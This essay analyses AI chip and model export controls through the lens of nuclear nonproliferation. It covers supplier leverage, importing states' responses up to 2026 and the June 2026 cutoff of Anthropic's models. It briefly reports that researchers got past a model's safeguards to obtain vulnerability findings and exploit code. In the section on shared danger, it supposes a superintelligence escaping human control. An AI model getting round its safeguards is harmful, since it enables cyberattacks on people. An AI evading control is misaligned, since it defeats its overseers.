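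Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that this depends on competition. Suppliers who fear losing a sale offer better equipment, lower prices and looser conditions. The great powers can prevent this by organising suppliers into a cartel with common rules, which is harder when their rivalry is intense. Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, then compared the trade with the spread of nuclear weapons. The table also gives the average interval between new nuclear states.

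| Period | Great-power relations | New nuclear states | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two superpowers, intense rivalry | 7 | 4.3 years |
| 1975–90 | Two superpowers, milder rivalry | 2 | 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | One dominant power | 1 (South Africa gave its weapons up) | 24 years |

The slowdown fits the theory, but it depends heavily on how researchers classify a few states. Gheorghe counts India from its 1974 explosion, while some other researchers do not because India called the explosion peaceful. If India were counted from the 1980s instead, there would be six new nuclear states in the first period and three in the second, or about one every five years in both. Statistical studies that record every country in every year also depend on how a few states are classified, because they have thousands of observations but, by Gheorghe's count, only two dozen states had ever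 sought nuclear weapons or the ability to build them quickly. Miller notes in the review of Gerzhoy's work that many datasets leave out West Germany.

Gheorghe's case studies show more directly how buyers used competition. In 1967 the Soviet Union offered Romania a power reactor on condition that it use Soviet fuel and return the spent fuel, which would have prevented Romania from keeping the plutonium. Although Romania was a Soviet ally, it could also negotiate with Canada, Italy, Sweden, West Germany and the United States. Canada's offer was so generous that the head of its reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Romania later bought French equipment for handling spent fuel on easier terms than the Americans offered, and Romanian scientists extracted plutonium in 1985.

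Romania had also signed the NPT. Its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, said privately in 1975 that the treaty would not stop the country from building nuclear weapons if it became able to and decided to. Romania abandoned its weapons effort after Ceaușescu's overthrow in 1989. Gheorghe attributes this to a tighter market, which left Romania unable to buy what it still needed, but the change of government is at least as plausible an explanation.

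South Korea started too late to benefit in the same way, and in 1976 it gave up its planned French plutonium plant under American pressure. The United States also pressed the other suppliers. It got France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold the reactors South Korea wanted unless Seoul cancelled the French deal.

If a state depends on the United States but can buy nuclear technology elsewhere, Miller would expect an American threat to work, because Washington can also withdraw trade, aid and troops. Gheorghe expects such threats to fail while another supplier is willing to sell. The South Korean case can't settle this disagreement, because the United States threatened South Korea and closed off its other suppliers at the same time.

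Other researchers have studied why the superpowers moved from competing for buyers to restricting them. Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, attribute the sharing of the 1950s to competition between two blocs. The blocs' leaders shamed and outbid each other, then cooperated to put safeguards on what they had shared. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the superpowers colluded to limit the spread of nuclear weapons because it had disrupted their alliances. They reason that if one superpower let its allies have the bomb, the other would do the same, and both would lose influence.

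Coe and Vaynman studied data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the NPT or broke it, and concluded that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. They also argue that the superpowers were able to coerce a few states only because most of the others complied voluntarily, in return for the treaty's benefits. Dependence alone would not have been enough. Two superpowers that tried to impose an AI agreement on dozens of unwilling governments could find it very difficult, even if they controlled all the chips.

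U.S. leverage over nuclear nonproliferation may now be weakening. Bell and Tretter (2023) expect the United States to be less able to make and uphold nonproliferation deals, and to have to "pay more" for the ones it makes.

### Where AI suppliers could have more leverage

Dependent states are more likely to show restraint in AI than they were in nuclear technology because AI chips have fewer suppliers. When South Korea sought its first nuclear power plants in the 1960s, companies from five countries made offers. A government that wants a large cluster of the best AI chips has far fewer suppliers to choose from. But even a market with few manufacturers becomes competitive if their governments disagree about whom to supply, or if China can offer an adequate substitute. According to Gheorghe's theory, intense rivalry between Washington and Beijing makes a lasting supplier cartel unlikely.

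Verification should also favour restraint, at least for large training runs. Miller found that civil nuclear programmes made secret weapons programmes easier to detect. Something similar applies to AI, because foreign suppliers and operators already know a good deal about a dependent state's data centres. Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run, and the auditor would learn nothing else about the work.

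Scher and colleagues would give inspectors physical access to chips at first, because they doubt that remote checks are reliable enough yet. They would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check research into better algorithms, which needs far less equipment. A dependent government would find it easier to trust limits on its neighbours' training runs than limits on their research, so it is more likely to accept limits on training runs.

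A new AI regime would also start without a reputation. Kaplow (2013) found that past violations of the nuclear regime affected later compliance. The theory is that a state's willingness to comply depends on whether it thinks others will. A few early violations, even small ones, could therefore do lasting damage to an AI agreement.

### What makes AI harder to control

Nuclear suppliers could sell a country reactors but refuse to sell the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which it would need to make material for a bomb. AI has no such clear dividing line, because many of the chips that run a useful model can also help train a dangerous one. A supplier can limit the size of clusters or sell only remote access, but either restriction leaves the buyer more exposed to a cutoff than a country with its own reactor and a stock of fuel.

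AI's commercial value could make a dependent state more or less likely to show restraint. If AI becomes essential to most industries, losing it would hurt far more than losing nuclear fuel, which should strengthen a supplier's threat to cut off access. But a cutoff would also hurt the supplier's own companies more, and the buyer would have more reason to build its own supply. High commercial value probably makes restraint more likely only where a cutoff would clearly follow a violation, and less likely where buyers expect suppliers to keep selling after one.

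Private ownership is another obstacle. Gheorghe treats each supplier country as a single actor because nuclear companies generally needed government permission to export. But an American company, Vitro International, helped design the Indian plant that extracted plutonium for the 1974 explosion, apparently without needing an American licence. AI companies own most of the relevant chips and models and can sell access over the internet. Unless governments license that access as well as chip exports, a dependent state has less reason to expect consequences for breaking an agreement.

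A state can also copy a trained model, whereas copying the design of an enrichment plant produces no uranium. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level requires protection that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the two highest levels are meant to stop states. A government that could steal a model, or download a good one that its developer had released, would have less to fear from losing access, provided it had enough chips to run the model. Easy copying therefore makes restraint less likely and reduces the value to everyone else of a promise not to train models.

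Falling computing requirements have a similar effect over time. A bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, despite advances in physics since 1945. In AI, Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to rapidly improve the models that can be trained with a given amount of computation, so reaching any fixed capability should take less and less computation. A supplier that can deny a state a dangerous capability today may not be able to in a few years. It could still keep that state from building the most advanced AI, so falling requirements matter less for limits on the most advanced systems than for limits on a fixed capability, such as helping to design a biological weapon.

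Belfield concedes that the nuclear comparison would be much less persuasive if algorithms improved significantly, if more computation stopped producing better models, or if developers could spread training across many sites. Some doubt that governments could build similar institutions for AI, but Belfield replies that the nuclear regime also took decades and grew in small steps, and that governments have already taken the first steps for AI. Scher and colleagues want governments to act sooner, because the longer they wait, the more chips will have spread and the weaker today's chokepoints may be. If they are right about falling costs, an AI regime that grew as slowly as the nuclear one would arrive after suppliers had lost much of their leverage.

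### Protection and shared danger

The United States was able to offer West Germany and South Korea the protection of its own forces in place of a bomb. An ally that gives up a national AI programme has no equally clear substitute, which makes restraint less likely. American troops can deter an invasion, but they cannot keep the ally's economy from becoming dependent on foreign AI or protect it from an AI system that escapes human control. Existing alliances still give Washington a powerful threat, but it would use that threat to get an AI safety agreement only if it wanted one.

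The strongest reason for a dependent state to favour limits is that AI could harm countries that never build it. Nuclear weapons endanger a country without them mainly if someone decides to attack it or a neighbour, whereas a superintelligence that its developers could not control might kill everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of this is unacceptable, and that governments could support a halt for other reasons, such as the risk of mass unemployment or war between the great powers.

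The shared danger from superintelligence makes a dependent state more likely to want an agreement, but not necessarily one like the NPT. If the leading AI powers are allowed to keep advancing, a small state that gives up its own modest programme removes very little of the danger. *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (Miller 2024) reports that American policies on arms control and disarmament were not a major factor in whether key countries committed themselves to the nuclear regime. This is limited evidence that a leading AI power could restrict others without restricting itself, because a non-nuclear state could be reasonably safe while the superpowers kept their arsenals, as long as nobody used them. With superintelligence, the leaders' own development would be the main danger, so a dependent state that takes the danger seriously has much more reason to insist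 that they stop too.

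## How importing states responded to chip export controls

In nuclear trade, dependence seems to have restrained states when their supplier could credibly cut them off and no rival supplier would step in. Since 2022, American export controls have limited who can buy the best AI chips, which makes it possible to look for the same pattern in AI. Importing states have had to accept the American terms, keep a Chinese alternative open, or let companies on their territory evade the rules. Most have accepted many of the terms, but these mainly control who uses the chips and how well they are guarded, and place almost no limits on how dangerous a buyer's AI may be.

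### How the rules reached third countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes US chip export controls. It first aimed them at China, then widened them because smugglers could send chips to China through other countries and Chinese companies could rent chips abroad.

| Date | What changed | Effect on third countries |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS required licences to sell the best AI chips to China | Little direct effect |
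| October 2023 | BIS extended the requirement to more than 40 other countries | The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia needed licences |
| January 2025 | BIS sorted all countries into three tiers | Most countries faced caps on imports |
| May 2025 | BIS abandoned the tiers | The caps never took effect |
| July 2025 | President Trump ordered an American AI export programme | Groups of companies could offer packages of American chips, models and software with government support |
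| July 2026 | BIS exempted the UAE's government and some companies from licences | Easier access for the UAE |
| November 2026 | BIS required licences for five more countries and restricted renting to Chinese companies | Slower imports and fewer customers for data centres in South-east Asia |

The three-tier system the United States announced in January 2025 came closest to a general offer of chips in return for accepting American terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) left 18 close allies almost unrestricted and allowed almost no exports to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. A country in the middle tier could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, enough for a small frontier project. It could double that limit by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and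 technology security. Companies that met stricter standards for protecting their data centres could import more.

*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes these conditions as "safety and security mitigations", but they mostly addressed theft and diversion. No government had to decide whether to accept them, because on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the framework was due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce it.

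For the next 18 months, BIS enforced chip licence requirements only for the countries on its older lists and for companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country, wherever they operated. The Gulf states were on those lists and had to bargain for their chips, while Malaysian and Singaporean companies could generally buy them freely. This difference explains much of the four countries' behaviour.

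The rules in force in December 2026 took effect on 19 November. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is an American company or its subsidiary. Chips for a Malaysian-owned data centre therefore need a licence, but chips for Microsoft's Malaysian site don't. The exemption is likely to increase the share of foreign computing power that American companies operate, which Richardson and colleagues already put at about half.

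The new rules also restrict renting computing power. Until November, Chinese companies could generally use cloud computing outside China, as Epoch AI noted, but this now holds only for smaller amounts. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Data centres already above this limit have 90 days to get a licence. The limit is not especially low, since 760 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could do the calculations behind DeepSeek-R1 in about five months.

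### Europe's complaint about the middle tier

The 2025 framework put 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, in the middle tier, and the other ten, including Germany and France, in the top tier. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected the day Washington announced it. They argued that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish ministers also objected. The caps would also have divided the EU's single market, where goods are supposed to move freely between members.

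These European states responded to the framework by asking the United States, their supplier, for better treatment, although Leicht thought that middle powers barely reacted. They did not propose common rules on AI, ask for a say in how Washington wrote its controls, threaten to buy from China, or offer new security commitments in return for a higher tier.

BIS dropped the framework within four months, as importing states had wanted, though probably not because of their efforts. Morrison Foerster notes that industry had protested as well as allies, and a new president had taken office in the meantime. Still, the episode gave importing states a reason to treat American terms as negotiable. A government that expects the rules to change within months has little reason to make a permanent commitment to satisfy them.

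### The UAE gives up Chinese suppliers

G42, the UAE's leading AI company, used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies when the United States extended its chip licensing to the country in 2023. That December, G42's chief executive said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the American and Chinese sides. By February 2024 it had sold its Chinese shareholdings. Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, with security assurances that the American and UAE governments supported.

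The UAE's largest reward came in May 2025, when it and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of power, enough to run several million Nvidia H100 chips. According to press reports, the preliminary terms would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In November 2025, the United States gave G42 a much smaller first approval, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

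The July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), went much further. It exempted Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, from chip licence requirements. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 received the same exemption only until 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again.

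The UAE got far more computing power than most countries its size could hope for, but under the ownership condition its best-known AI company may have to stop being Emirati to keep buying chips freely. That condition makes Chatham House's description of the UAE as a valued partner and not a vassal state look optimistic.

The UAE complied more fully than the other three importers. Chips were clearly part of the reason, since G42 broke with Chinese hardware soon after the licensing rule. But the July rule also cites the UAE's support for an American military operation and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, so chips were not the only reason. A country that relied on the United States only for chips might have conceded less.

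The UAE's privilege also lost some of its value in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell certain advanced chips to China itself. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume that its maker sells for use in the United States. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced a similar loss when India gained access to civil nuclear trade without giving up its weapons.

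### Saudi Arabia bargains with money

Saudi Arabia came under the same licensing rule in 2023 but began bargaining later. In May 2025, just before a visit by President Trump, it launched Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. The country promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and Nvidia said it would supply Humain with 18,000 GB300 chips, followed by several hundred thousand more over five years.

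Humain then waited six months for permission. In November 2025, as Saudi Arabia raised its investment promise to nearly $1 trillion, Washington gave Humain the same allowance as G42, up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent. That covered the first order but only a small part of the long-term plan. Approving chips in stages lets the supplier keep its leverage, because the buyer has to keep applying for more. It also limits what the supplier loses if the buyer breaks the terms.

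Saudi Arabia complied with the conditions on American chips but hedged by keeping ties to Chinese technology. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) names the state oil company Aramco among the institutions that seem relatively relaxed about building on Chinese AI models, and Richardson and colleagues found both Chinese and American data-centre operators in the country. The published terms don't show whether Washington tolerated these ties or could not get Saudi Arabia to end them.

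### Malaysia accepts the rules but keeps Chinese investors

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Some of the demand comes from Chinese companies that cannot get enough of the best chips at home, so Malaysia profits from both the supply of American chips and the shortage that American controls create in China.

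In May 2025, in Malaysia's best-known attempt at hedging, a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 servers with Huawei's Ascend AI chips by 2026 as part of a national AI system. A week earlier, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had warned that using Ascend chips could break American export law. The announcement drew attention in Washington, and the deputy minister's office withdrew it within about a day. The trade ministry said the government had no part in the project.

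In July 2025, soon after press reports that the United States planned to restrict AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia began requiring a permit for anyone re-exporting American AI chips. This suggests that a credible threat of restrictions could change Malaysia's policy before any took effect.

Two days after the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its November 2026 rules, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply. The US government then blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and six affiliates on suspicion of diverting Nvidia hardware to China. Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with these companies.

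But Johari also told parliament that Malaysia could not properly enforce the rules because it did not know who was importing the chips. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), he asked Washington for a list of importers. This is a serious problem for any AI agreement that relies on host governments to check data centres. Malaysia can legally inspect the large clusters on its territory, but its supplier has better records. A simple national register, like Norway's, would make Malaysia a more useful member of a safety regime and less dependent on American information.

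Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also limited Malaysia's cooperation. He said on 1 December that Malaysia would let Washington require American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). Anwar defended the concession by saying Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

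Malaysia therefore complied with the rules on American chips and hedged by protecting Chinese investment. Some companies on its territory may have evaded the rules, but that does not show the government wanted them to. Anwar's refusal was also less damaging to Malaysia than it might seem, because it concerned factories, while the November rules restrict what Chinese companies can do with American chips in data centres.

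### Singapore prosecutes fraud

Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it can prosecute people who lie to get around them. Its prosecutors allege that companies bought servers by making false statements to the sellers, then sent the servers to Malaysia. The servers may have contained Nvidia chips subject to American export controls. Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, reports that Singapore has charged five people and four companies since the investigation began. The offences include fraud and money laundering under Singapore's own law.

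One of the five, a company director, faces charges over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight chips, a common number, they would have held about 7,300 in total, or around 1% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Even a successful prosecution on this scale would not affect most of the trade.

Billing records make diversion hard to spot. Tham (2026), in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, notes that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but that only 1% of the chips were used there. Most of the difference comes from companies that order through Singapore and have the chips delivered elsewhere, which can be legal. An inspector would therefore greatly overestimate Singapore's computing power by looking only at sales, and would miss most of the trade by looking only at its data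 centres.

The Megaspeed case shows how much the United States and Singapore rely on each other for evidence. American officials inspected the company in Singapore in June 2025, after local police and customs had opened an investigation. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The United States did not blacklist it until November 2026, and a criminal investigation is still under way. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that American law enforcement gave its investigators little help despite repeated requests. If two friendly governments with strong legal systems find it this hard to track chips, a treaty between rivals would need clearer duties to share evidence.

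After the November rules, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. In return, his government asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. But Singapore has not cut ties with China, and Capelouto lists Singapore, with Aramco, among those less worried about adapting Chinese models. Chatham House thinks this hedging suits Singapore because it has the expertise to run systems from several suppliers and can afford the extra cost.

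Singapore also came closest of the four to seeking common safety rules. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that its digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI with aviation, where manufacturers, airlines and international bodies share responsibility for safety. She mentioned a recent call with Norway and Finland that proposed practical steps on matters such as reporting safety incidents. The proposal was for cooperation among willing states without binding limits, and it would not make Singapore give up chips or models. Singapore's case shows that a state can hedge between suppliers, help one of them enforce its controls and still want common rules.

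### Why accepting security conditions is different from accepting safety limits

Security conditions restrict who can use the chips and how their owner must guard them, but unlike safety limits, they do not restrict what the owner or anyone else may develop. G42 could meet every published American condition and still train a model as dangerous as its chips allowed.

The UAE gave up Chinese suppliers in exchange for more computing power. This was a significant sacrifice, and others could at least partly check that the UAE had made it. The deal is good evidence that a supplier can get a dependent state to accept binding terms if the reward is large enough. It is much weaker evidence that the same state would accept safety limits. Under a safety agreement, the UAE might have to leave some of its new computing power unused or seek approval before large training runs. Those limits would make the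 reward less valuable, so the UAE would probably want more in return for agreeing.

Security conditions could still make a safety agreement easier to enforce. Customer checks, on-site inspections and records of chip locations would help inspectors find a forbidden training run. Governments that already allow these checks would have to accept fewer new intrusions. But importers might trust the checks less if one country had mainly used them against a rival.

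The controls could also push some states towards racing. The campus in Abu Dhabi gives the UAE a far better chance of hosting frontier training than it had when it bought from both the United States and China. Washington finds this acceptable if American companies run most of the chips. For a safety regime, it matters more whether those companies follow the same limits in Abu Dhabi as at home.

Four importers and a group of European complainants are too few to show how often dependence leads states to comply. They are also unusual, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia had money and energy, Malaysia had data centres and chip factories, and Singapore had a trading hub that American investigators needed to understand. A poor country with no data centres might accept the same terms and get nothing in return, or refuse them without anyone noticing.

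The cases are harder to interpret because Washington has not published the full security terms for G42 and Humain, which may include undisclosed limits on use or exceptions that weaken them. Malaysia and Singapore responded to the November rules only weeks ago, and governments often promise cooperation when a rule comes out. How the two governments respond to the first licence refusals will be a better test.

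### What Chinese chips and models change

Romania could turn to rival suppliers of nuclear technology, but states that import AI chips do not yet have much of an alternative in China. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a Shanghai AI conference, reports that Chinese practitioners consider Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. One described them as "less than H100". Huawei tries to compensate by linking as many as 8,192 chips into a single system, which helps with training but does less to reduce the cost of serving users.

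Quantity is an even bigger obstacle. Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia, and Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. China could supply a few prestigious projects abroad, as it might have done in Malaysia, but it could not replace American chips for many countries at once. This may change. Graylin and colleagues cite congressional projections that China will be able to make chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200 in 2028. That would still leave it several years behind the best American designs.

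For now, Chinese developers compete with dependent states for the same American chips. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, through partners outside China. Malaysia and other host countries therefore matter to China more as places to rent American chips than as buyers of Chinese ones. The November rules threaten this rental business, so host countries have a commercial reason to oppose strict enforcement even if they don't want to build frontier models themselves. A safety agreement that restricted training for foreign customers would face the same resistance.

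Chinese models are a much stronger alternative than Chinese chips. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download, modify and run the trained model without the developer's permission. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy that already runs on a country's own machines. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a state that uses them loses only some capability.

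At a United Nations AI conference in Geneva in July 2026, Chinese officials and executives offered such models to governments across the developing world. The cutoff of American models in June had made these offers more attractive. But Capelouto found that many officials were wary of models with undisclosed training data and a Chinese government slant on sensitive topics. Tanzania is developing a national model that local companies can build on with either Chinese or American AI. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

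The supply of open models is not guaranteed either. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin and colleagues that they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing. If Beijing imposed limits, countries could keep the models they had downloaded but would fall further behind as newer ones stayed closed.

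Open models also need chips, and most of the best chips are American. Washington therefore has much more leverage over whether a dependent state can train a frontier model than over whether it can use a slightly older one. It could threaten to withhold chips from a government that broke a limit on large training runs, and in 2026 that government would have few other places to buy them. The same threat would do little to stop someone from misusing an open model that already runs on a few servers.

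## The June 2026 cutoff of American models as a test

In June 2026 a US order cut foreigners off from two of the best AI models but left foreign governments' chips alone. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it hit close allies without warning, so comparing what they did before and after it gives a rough test of how dependent states react when a supplier withdraws. We would expect a government that concluded it must build its own AI to have started programmes it had not already planned, and one that wanted the protection of common rules to have proposed some.

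### From invitation to shutdown in ten days

In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join them. According to the Free Press Journal, the countries included Canada, France, Germany and Japan. The EU received an offer of access at about the same time, after weeks of negotiation.

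On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to anyone, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was open only to vetted cyber defenders. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

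The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if it was right, Washington was withholding a capability that foreigners could already get from China.

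| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic gave about 50 partners Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announced about 150 more partners |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreigners from both, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide |
| 26 June | Washington let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| Late June | OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group at Washington's request |
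| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted its order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after White House clearance |

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the terms in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. The conditions all applied to Anthropic, and no allied government had to promise anything to regain access to the models, so the episode doesn't show whether a state would accept restraint in return for access.

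Allies also lost only some of their access to American models. Anthropic's older models kept working. Techzine reports that at least some of the roughly 200 partners kept Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention by name, although the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, lost its invitation. Anthropic had shut down the two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everyone, including Americans. American organisations had an advantage only from 26 June, when they got Mythos 5 back while foreign ones still had neither model. Fable 5 was back five days later.

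The cutoff alarmed allies because of the precedent it set. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models instead of on chips. The research firm Gartner, cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, thought no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using, and expected it to happen again.

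After the limits on GPT-5.6, allies could no longer assume that switching to another American company would make them safe from a cutoff. Allies could have attributed the earlier order to Anthropic's feud with the US government. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. But GPT-5.6 came from OpenAI, which told the government which partners would get the early version and objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

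### What allies asked of Washington at Evian

The leaders of the G7, seven rich democracies including the United States, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, with the EU taking part. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that they discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. According to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026), these partners could be countries or companies and would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

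French President Emmanuel Macron led the bargaining. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes his meetings with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and with other leaders. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that both sides gained when Europeans used the best models, partly because their financial systems are connected. Sources quoted by The National (2026) suggested that Washington should share with trusted partners if it did not want China to catch up.

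All of these arguments appealed to American interests, and none came with an offer to limit AI development in Europe. The threat behind Macron's argument would also take years to carry out, because governments and companies are slow to change suppliers. Leicht told Axios that Chinese open models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, but that no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider.

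Macron also asked for common rules. AM 590 The Answer's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports both requests, and *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) gives more detail on the second. Macron wanted a platform where a few democracies would define standards, with a ministerial meeting planned for September. The platform's stated purpose was to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes. It would be closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group than to a safety treaty, because members would agree on whom to exclude but could keep developing whatever they liked.

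The summit's written results were modest. In a joint statement, the leaders told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The G7 Research Group, which tracks the summits' promises, thinks the substance of Evian's digital commitments more than made up for their small number. That judgment seems generous on access to models, because an assessment of financial risks does not give anyone a right to use Mythos.

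The Evian summit probably did little to end the cutoff. The Commerce Department lifted its order 13 days after the summit, but its published terms concern Anthropic's safeguards, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American. Private pressure from allies may still have helped.

Allied governments also did not get the guarantee they wanted, and could lose access to the next model as suddenly as they lost Fable 5. Michael Geist (2026), writing about Canada in July, concluded that the United States could still switch access on and off at its discretion. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, found that the administration was choosing which companies could use new models. A "trusted partner" programme now exists, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes it as a scheme for companies,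 with criteria that confuse applicants.

### Counting the responses

The table sorts the main public responses of Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU between 12 June and early December. It counts a joint G7 action once. The middle column shows what was already under way.

| Response | Before 12 June | After 12 June | Count after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | EU plan for more data centres and chip production; Canada's "AI for All" strategy (4 June) | No new programme | 0 |
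| Diversifying | The EU plan's aim of avoiding single dominant suppliers | Canada's warning about relying on a few American providers (14 June) | 1 |
| Bargaining for guaranteed access | Canadian and EU talks with Anthropic | G7 talks on trusted partners (16–17 June); Macron's meetings with AI companies (17 June); von der Leyen's appeal (17 June) | 3 |
| Seeking common rules | G7 code of conduct for AI companies (2023) | Macron's platform for democracies (15–17 June); G7 study of frontier AI's economic effects (17 June); British call for a G20 deal (30 November) | 3 |

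The totals are too small to mean much, and two of the seven entries are weak. Canada's was only a statement, and the G7 study counts as a step towards rules only on a generous reading. The dates are more informative. Six of the seven actions came within five days of the order, while the models were still unavailable, and most of the visible urgency faded once access returned. In October, Winter-Levy and colleagues looked at middle powers more widely and also found that many had yet to make serious moves of any kind.

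German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi both attended the G7 lunch with AI executives at Evian, but neither government followed it with a prominent initiative of its own on access to American models. Either government may have bargained in private, or bought more chips without linking the purchase to the June cutoff, and a count of public actions would miss either move.

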